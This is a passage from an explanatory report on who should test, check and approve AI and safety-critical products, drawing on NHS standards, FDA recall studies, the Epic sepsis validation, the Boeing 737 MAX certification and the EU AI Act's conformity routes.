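Transferred controls are a good reason to have two assessments. Suppose the maker of the X-ray software knows that it misses one collapsed lung in ten, and relies on a radiologist to read every X-ray soon afterwards. Before a hospital installs the software, every patient waits two hours for a reading. Afterwards, flagged patients wait 15 minutes, but the others move down the list and wait three hours. Among 100 patients with a collapsed lung, the average wait falls from 120 to 31.5 minutes, but the ten whom the software misses wait an hour longer than before. Only the hospital knows its night-time staffing well enough to notice this and set a limit on the wait.

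According to the review, health bodies for now only have to "have regard to" the two standards, although NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, still called compliance "legally required" in a copy from July 2026. Parliament has strengthened the law on information standards so that health bodies "must comply" (since July 2025) and so that the duty can extend to IT suppliers (since February 2026). The current versions of the two standards date from 2018 and don't use these powers, but NHS England expects future versions to do so. Suppliers still have a strong commercial reason to comply, because the NHS expects it of the technology it adopts.

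NHS England also concedes that the standards do not adequately cover the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups with makers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. All the groups wanted the standards to remain mandatory, and all found gaps, including on AI. They also considered current enforcement insufficient. A public consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

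Device regulation is changing too. In September 2026, an independent commission published its recommendations in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK. The commission wants makers, care providers, health professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, contracts between makers and providers should state which risk controls each side will maintain, so that frontline staff don't have to deal with every problem after installation. In the X-ray example, the contract could set the longest permitted wait for an unflagged picture and name the person who monitors it.

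The commission also recommends a way to authorise planned changes in advance, much as the American plans do. A staged route to market would let suitably prepared hospitals use a product under extra controls while they gather the evidence for full authorisation. The commission is concerned that many makers place their own AI products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about what those products do. In earlier research for the commission, 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current rules were sufficient to ensure safety and performance.

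The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). It has set out first steps for each, but hospitals and makers must follow the existing rules until new ones replace them.

### What recalls show about missing evidence

The United States has authorized enough AI devices for researchers to study whether weak evidence at authorization leads to problems later. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They used the agency's public summaries to sort the devices into three groups: no reported clinical validation, testing on existing data, and testing in a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start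 of the study. The 510(k) route does not require a prospective trial.

Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled at least once. Some had been recalled more than once, and Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events in total. Of these, 109 involved errors of diagnosis or measurement. Seventy-nine (43 per cent) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. After adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and period of clearance, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

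If 3 per cent of validated devices were recalled, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean a recall rate of about 8 per cent for unvalidated devices. That difference matters to a regulator, but 92 per cent of the unvalidated devices would still have no recall, and the lack of a recall would not show that they worked. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers, but did not give a different count.

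*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) found a weaker link. The study followed 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, after a median of 458 days. At any given time, devices with missing information on clinical studies had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could plausibly be slightly lower or more than three times as high. The paper concludes that missing information was associated with more recalls, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

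The two studies also draw on largely the same population of devices, so the second is more a reanalysis than an independent confirmation. Together they make it plausible that poorly validated devices cause more problems, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, about ten times as many recalls per device as other companies. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible reason is that large companies sell more units, so more doctors can notice a fault. An error that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably show up in a hospital chain with a million patients, but may never show up in a clinic with 500.

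Recalls therefore depend on how good a device is, how widely people use it and how closely they monitor it. A maker that checks its product every week and withdraws it at the first problem has more recalls than one that never checks. Some recalls have little to do with AI; for example, 27 of the 182 concerned physical or biochemical hazards. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls, and could see only the validation that the public summaries mentioned. Recall data can't show how often a device is wrong, how many patients it harms, or whether patients would have done better without it.

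### Testing a deployed model in a hospital

A hospital can measure some of this directly by comparing a model's outputs with what happened to its own patients. One of the best-known examples concerns a sepsis warning program made by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and used at the time by hundreds of American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the program at the University of Michigan's hospitals by researchers who had not developed it. They compared its scores with a definition of sepsis based on patients' records, for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019.

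Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the program raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis. Staff who responded to every alert would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis. The program missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. Its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, whereas Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83.

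The test covers one hospital system and an old version of the program, and a different definition of sepsis would change the numbers. It also does not show whether the alerts helped the patients who received them. To find that out, researchers would need to compare those patients with similar patients treated without alerts. But the test does show poor performance that recall records can miss, because software can work exactly as its maker built it, perform this poorly on a particular hospital's patients, and never be recalled.

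Hospitals can run a smaller version of this test before they rely on a product. The hospital runs the program in shadow mode for a few months, then counts the cases the program would have caught. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, about 1,500 stays would include 100 cases. If the program caught 33 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 24 and 43 per cent. That range is wide, but it is enough to reject a supplier's claim of 80 per cent. A small hospital may lack the staff to do even this, which is a reason for hospitals to share their results.

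### Who answers for records that AI wrote

AI can also write the documents that are supposed to prove a product's quality. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that it had inspected the previous October. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) reports that the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

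The agency objected that nobody had properly reviewed the documents, which violated an existing rule on the duties of a drug maker's quality unit. It did not object to the use of AI itself. The investigators also found that the company had distributed products without first validating its manufacturing process. The company replied that it had not known of this requirement because it had never appeared in the AI agent's output. The agency did not accept this excuse. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear anything an AI agent produces for this purpose.

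The matrix by Erdmann and colleagues helps explain what went wrong. Their example of control stage 2 is a program that writes a report for an operator to approve. Purolea used AI for this kind of work but skipped the approval, so the program had more control in practice than anyone had decided to give it.

Reading every document carefully would not have been enough to reveal that process validation was missing. A reviewer can find a wrong temperature by checking the procedure, but to notice this omission, the reviewer would have needed to know the regulations independently or work from a list of requirements that did not come from the AI agent. Using AI to draft procedures also does not shorten the time needed to review them. If an agent drafts 200 procedures in an afternoon and each takes an hour to review, one person working 40 hours a week will need five weeks.

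The letter is weak evidence about the harm AI did at Purolea. The investigators also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microorganisms. With those problems, it could well have received a warning letter even if people had written all its records. The agency is clear, though, that Purolea's owner remains responsible for the quality of the company's drugs, whether a person or AI drafted the records. This resembles its long-standing view of contractors, whom it regards as extensions of the manufacturer.

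## Who builds, who checks and who approves

The FDA holds a drug maker responsible for work that contractors or AI agents do on its behalf. Regulators also delegate work, sometimes to the company they regulate. The best-documented failure of this arrangement involved the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control function that contributed to both crashes was conventional software, not AI, but investigators established who had checked it and who knew what about it.

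### How Boeing's engineers approved Boeing's aircraft

The function, called MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing originally allowed each activation to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

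The FAA has delegated certification work to private engineers for decades. Under the version Boeing used, the company chose and managed a unit of its own employees, who checked evidence and approved it on the FAA's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

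Investigators found that information never reached the people who needed it. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. According to the final report of a House of Representatives committee (2020), a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some members of the delegated unit knew this, but nobody told the FAA. The US transport department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, while key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training did not. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that MCAS was never evaluated as a complete function in the certification documents.

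In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 per cent of the unit's members who responded also perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Engineers who approve work for the regulator while their employer sets their pay have an obvious reason to keep quiet, though the survey does not show that pressure changed any particular decision about MCAS.

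In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which still allows the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers but adds conditions. The FAA must now approve each member of the units that do this work at makers of large aircraft, and company managers may not interfere with their work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind it. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but could still penalise them through pay and layoff rankings.

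### Which lessons apply to AI

Some of these lessons do not depend on the technology. MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification relied on a wrong assumption about pilots, so this was mainly a failure of validation. A carmaker would make the same mistake if it assumed, without testing, that drivers take over within four seconds when automatic braking switches itself off. After Boeing quadrupled the function's range of movement in 2016, the earlier safety assessment no longer described the aircraft, just as tests of a detector do not cover the version produced by retraining it. The FAA's experience shows that a regulator's staff can have the relevant facts and still miss the danger if nobody has the job of assessing the whole function.

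Other lessons are harder to apply to AI. Giving regulators more documents would help less with AI than it would have with MCAS. An engineer with the right documents could have seen that MCAS depended on one sensor, but no design document would reveal that a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users. Regulators would also need test results, and methods they could trust. The FAA deals with a handful of companies that make large airliners and bring out a new type every few years, whereas thousands of firms make AI products and may update them every month. A law that requires the regulator to approve each company's internal checkers by name could hardly work on that scale.

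The crashes also do not prove that delegation generally fails, because the FAA delegated work on many other aircraft that have very good safety records. Nobody knows how safe those aircraft would have been if the FAA had done all the work itself. The case against letting a manufacturer's employees approve its product is strongest when the employees lack protection and the regulator cannot tell which of their decisions to examine.

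### Three routes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act also leaves much of the checking to private companies. Before a maker can sell a high-risk AI system in the EU, the system must go through conformity assessment, which shows that it meets set requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) of the German Accreditation Body, describes the possible routes. The table combines these routes with the dates and changes in the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

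| AI system | Who assesses it | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
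| AI in cars, aircraft and, since the amendment, machinery | Whoever the sector's own law requires, once that law includes the Act's requirements | No common date |

The pedestrian detector belongs in the last row. Jacobs and colleagues point out that no procedure for assessing the AI Act's requirements yet applies to vehicles, and that the Act sets no date for one. Until one does, the detector goes through ordinary vehicle approval. The second row is also surprising, because a maker may assess its own AI even when it protects a power or water supply.

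The software that finds collapsed lungs would normally follow the third route. The notified body that reviews it as a medical device also checks it against the AI Act, so the maker does not need two separate assessments. Few outside assessors of AI have powers like those of the notified body. It can ask for access to the data used for training and testing, and it must run its own tests if the maker's are not satisfactory. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model, including its parameters.

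The amendment closed one gap in this route. Jacobs and colleagues had criticised the original Act because, for some products, it required the assessor to examine the system but not the maker's quality management. They also criticised the European Commission's first proposal for an amendment, which would have let an assessor examine only the quality management. The final law requires the assessor to examine both. This matters for a learned component because testing shows how one version performs, while an audit of the organisation shows how it will handle the next version.

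An AI safety component counts as high-risk under this route only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment, which leaves another gap. European medical law exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, even when a failure could be fatal, so the high-risk rules don't cover their AI at all. Jacobs and colleagues want lawmakers to correct this urgently. In effect, the Act uses the procedure set by an older law as a proxy for how dangerous a system is, and most of those laws were written before anyone considered AI in the products.

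### Late standards and few assessors

The EU postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028, mainly because the harmonised standards were late. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, which covers quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so makers did not yet have an agreed way to test their products' robustness.

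This delay also affects who does the checking. A maker of face recognition can assess its own system only if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Some product laws offer a similar choice, which the amendment keeps only for makers who apply standards that also cover all the AI requirements. If the standards are still incomplete when the rules take effect, more makers will need a notified body at the same time.

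Those bodies may be scarce. The European Union gives slow national preparations for conformity assessment as another reason for the postponement. For now, notified bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in those products, if authorities have checked their competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months. It would end six months before the product rules apply, leaving authorities that time to process the last applications before makers need the certificates. A single application procedure should speed this up.

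BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the German inspection company DEKRA as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric AI. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but an EU member state must still designate it before it can act as a notified body.

Products already on sale get further relief. The law firm Cooley explains that a maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling that model as long as its design stays materially the same. X-ray software launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years without an assessment under the Act, even if the hospitals' scanners and patients changed.

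Critics disagree about what the amendment should have done. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) describes the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and the changes as "more cosmetic than real". Jacobs and colleagues think the Act leaves some dangerous products unchecked. Both criticisms can be right, because a law can demand too much paperwork for one product and exempt a more dangerous one.

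### Britain trains assessors while America debates

*Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI are overcome. Reaching that figure would take growth of at least 30 per cent a year. Independent assessors make up only a small part of this market, which also includes companies that check their own AI.

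The roadmap considered three ways to ensure the quality of assessments: registering or certifying the professionals, certifying the assessment process, and accrediting the firms. The government chose to begin with the professionals. The law firm Wiggin (2025) reports that the government considered the market too young for general rules on certifying firms. The government planned a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework and a fund for new assessment methods. Burges Salmon, another law firm, notes that the UK's national accreditation body had not accredited any of the existing certifications for AI assurance.

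Starting with people is reasonable because every later scheme will need them. But even a well-trained auditor cannot certify a detector as robust if the available attacks miss its weaknesses, the problem the German matrix was designed to track. The British plan creates no general duty to hire an assessor, so a maker that expects a bad result can avoid an assessment unless a customer or a sector's regulator insists on one. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so the roadmap's longer-term plans are less certain.

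The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys US proposals for outside assessment from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry. The centre, an advocacy group, expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. It also warns that assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to, that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An earlier Senate bill, the VET AI Act of 2024, would have had the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, without requiring any company to use an assessor.

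| | EU | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Legal duties for high-risk systems | A profession of assessors | Competing proposals |
| Must makers use an outside assessor? | For some systems | No general duty | Depends on the sector; general proposals vary |
| Main weakness | Duties agreed before the standards and assessors were ready | Makers can avoid an assessment they might fail | No agreed general scheme |

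Existing American rules for aircraft and medical devices continue to apply whatever happens to these proposals. For safety-critical products, Europe's approach of setting a legal deadline before the standards are finished has an advantage, because it gives firms a reason to train assessors and complete the standards. The drawback became clear with the postponement, when lawmakers had to choose between enforcing duties that nobody could yet check properly and leaving the products under the old rules.

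### What each group can offer

Makers argue that they should do most of the work because they understand their systems best. They have the data, the failed experiments and the engineers who remember why the team rejected an earlier design. This is a good argument for having makers produce the evidence but a poor one for letting them judge it, since Boeing knew about the ten-second reaction and the FAA did not.

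Makers also want speed, which can benefit the public too. Suppose automatic braking would save 20 lives a year, so 10 people would die because of a six-month review. Suppose also that the system may contain a hidden fault that would kill 60 people before anyone noticed, and that the review would catch half of such faults. If the probability of the fault is *p*, the review would save an average of 0.5 × 60 × *p* = 30*p* lives, which is more than 10 only if *p* is above one in three. For a fault that would kill 600 people, the threshold falls to one in thirty. A long review is therefore not automatically the safe choice, but a maker losing sales every week is badly placed to estimate *p*.

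Confidentiality is the makers' other main concern. A competitor could learn a lot from a detector's training data, and an attacker from its parameters. These risks justify controlling access, for example by allowing it only on the maker's own computers and under a duty of secrecy, but not refusing it. The amended AI Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs, but exempts suppliers of most free, open-source components. Without such an agreement, a medical company that buys a trained model might be unable to answer its notified body's questions.

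Test bodies offer independence, but the companies they assess are also their customers. A body that fails too many products may lose business to a more lenient one. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses part of this problem for bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for such certifiers, which forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. Someone who has advised a company on its system must wait two years before auditing it. These rules stop auditors from assessing their own work, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The standard also does not cover the certification of AI products or components, such as a pedestrian detector.

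How auditors are appointed, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories usually chose and paid their own auditors, and many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The study does not show which of the changes mattered most, and measuring pollution is simpler than testing AI. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than any test body's assurance of its own impartiality,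 and an AI regulator could copy the method.

Regulators can refuse approval, demand documents and order a recall, which no test agency or professor can do, but their weakness is expertise. The EU unit that evaluates the most advanced general-purpose models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it has to choose its cases carefully. A regulator that relies on outside experts, as is usually suggested, still needs enough knowledge of its own to notice when they are wrong. It can recheck a random sample of certificates instead of repeating every test. If it rechecks one in twenty, a test body that wrongly passes 30 products has a 79 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>).

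Academics invented many of the methods that everyone else uses and have shown where they fail. They published the scrambling test that revealed flaws in some saliency maps, and the attacks that broke supposedly robust networks. But they seldom have access to commercial products. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis program had access because their own university's hospitals used it. Academics also advance their careers more by finding new results than by repeating standard tests, so universities are better suited to challenging methods than to routine certification. Some academics take money from the industry and need the same rules on conflicts of interest as everyone else.

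### Grading the checker and the safeguard

All four groups speak of "independent" checks, but they don't always mean the same thing. *R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, proposes grades of independence. The car safety examples are not from *R-BED*.

| Grade | Who produced the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The start-up tests its own detector |
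| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | A second team tests it, but both report to the head of development |
| I2 | A function within the organisation that has its own reporting line | A safety department that reports to the board |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A public laboratory with its own budget |

A paid test agency fits none of these grades exactly. It is outside the company, but it has some commercial stake in the outcome if a lenient verdict brings repeat business. Assigning agencies at random and paying them a fixed fee would move them closer to I3. Srivastava cautions that independence does not make evidence correct, and an impartial outside tester can still be wrong if its method is poor.

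A second scale grades the safeguards meant to stop a failure from causing harm. Suppose the car has a monitor that warns the driver when dirt blocks the camera. At L0, the monitor exists. At L1, reviewers have examined its design and confirmed that the detector cannot override it. At L2, someone has measured its performance against a threshold set in advance. If the threshold is one failure in a hundred, 299 blocked-camera trials without a failure are enough to meet it at 95 per cent confidence. At L3, an independent party graded I2 or I3 has verified the result.

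If a danger is severe or irreversible, a safeguard has to reach L2 before anyone may rely on it, and Srivastava expects L3. In its assessment, Boeing in effect treated the pilots' quick reaction as a safeguard. Boeing assumed a reaction time of four seconds, but the measured time was over ten. That would have kept the safeguard at L1 at best, so Boeing could not have relied on it. The scale is easy to apply correctly in hindsight, but at the time somebody would first have had to list the pilots as a safeguard.

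Under another rule, the approver in high-consequence cases must not be responsible for either the evaluation or the business, and at least some of the evidence must come from outside the team that builds or operates the system. European practice partly follows the same principle. Notified bodies often both examine a product and issue its certificate, but ISO/IEC 17065, the standard accreditors prefer for most of this work, requires people who did not examine the product to make the final decision.

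Srivastava works through only one example, an invented customer-service agent that pays refunds, and states that nobody has validated any part of the method. One untested hypothesis is that independent checkers find failures that self-assessment misses. This is plausible, and the Boeing and Michigan cases support it, but people remember those cases because the outsiders found something.

### A division of the work

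The following table combines R-BED's grades with the strengths and weaknesses of each group. No law or standard prescribes it in this form. The last column applies to systems that could kill someone.

| Task | Who does it | Who contributes or challenges | Minimum safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop test methods | Academics and test bodies | Makers supply data and known failures; regulators decide which methods count | A group with no stake in the method (I3) has repeated it |
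| Set pass marks | Regulators | Makers explain what is feasible; users and the public say what risk they accept | Fixed before testing begins |
| Produce evidence | Makers | Suppliers give access; operators supply local data | The development team's own tests (I0) count, but never alone; safeguards reach L2 |
| Check the evidence | Notified bodies or other test agencies | Academics try to break the system; regulators recheck a random sample | At least I2, preferably I3, with fresh test data; critical safeguards reach L3 |
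| Approve the product | Regulators, or notified bodies where the law says so | Makers and checkers answer questions | The people who decide neither built, tested nor sell it |
| Approve its use in one place | The hospital, fleet or factory | Makers disclose the risks they have passed on | A named person can refuse |
| Monitor operation | Operators and makers together | Regulators receive incident reports directly; academics analyse them | Somebody outside the monitoring team tests the alarms |

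Pass marks have their own row because makers often set them, as they do in the schemes for robustness and aviation. Regulators will need the makers' help to set a realistic pass mark, but the people who bear the risk should not learn afterwards that the maker chose it.

The customer is sometimes also the checker. Carmakers assess their suppliers and have a strong interest in finding faults before a recall, but they also want the part on time. Such a second-party assessment is useful evidence, but it still needs an outside check when lives are at stake. Under medical change control plans, the manufacturer checks each update. This can work if the regulator rechecks some of the updates, and thousands of them would be hard to manage any other way.

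The maker also needs to divide the work internally. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets an EU code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The code requires them to assign four responsibilities: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, overseeing it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The same split would suit a carmaker, where the project manager could own the risk, a safety team could monitor it, the board could oversee it and internal auditors could test the arrangement.

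The six-person start-up cannot do this. Its founder owns the risk, oversees it and probably wrote the training code, so none of its evidence can rise above I0. It would have to buy independence from outside, and the price hardly depends on the firm's size. A test of 30,000 encounters at €10 each costs €300,000, which is a minor expense for a large supplier but possibly a year's funding for the start-up. Small firms should still meet the same standard, because pedestrians need the same protection whoever built the vehicle. A public test track or a shared set of secret road recordings would reduce the cost for everyone, and regulators could pay for it with a levy on each approved vehicle.
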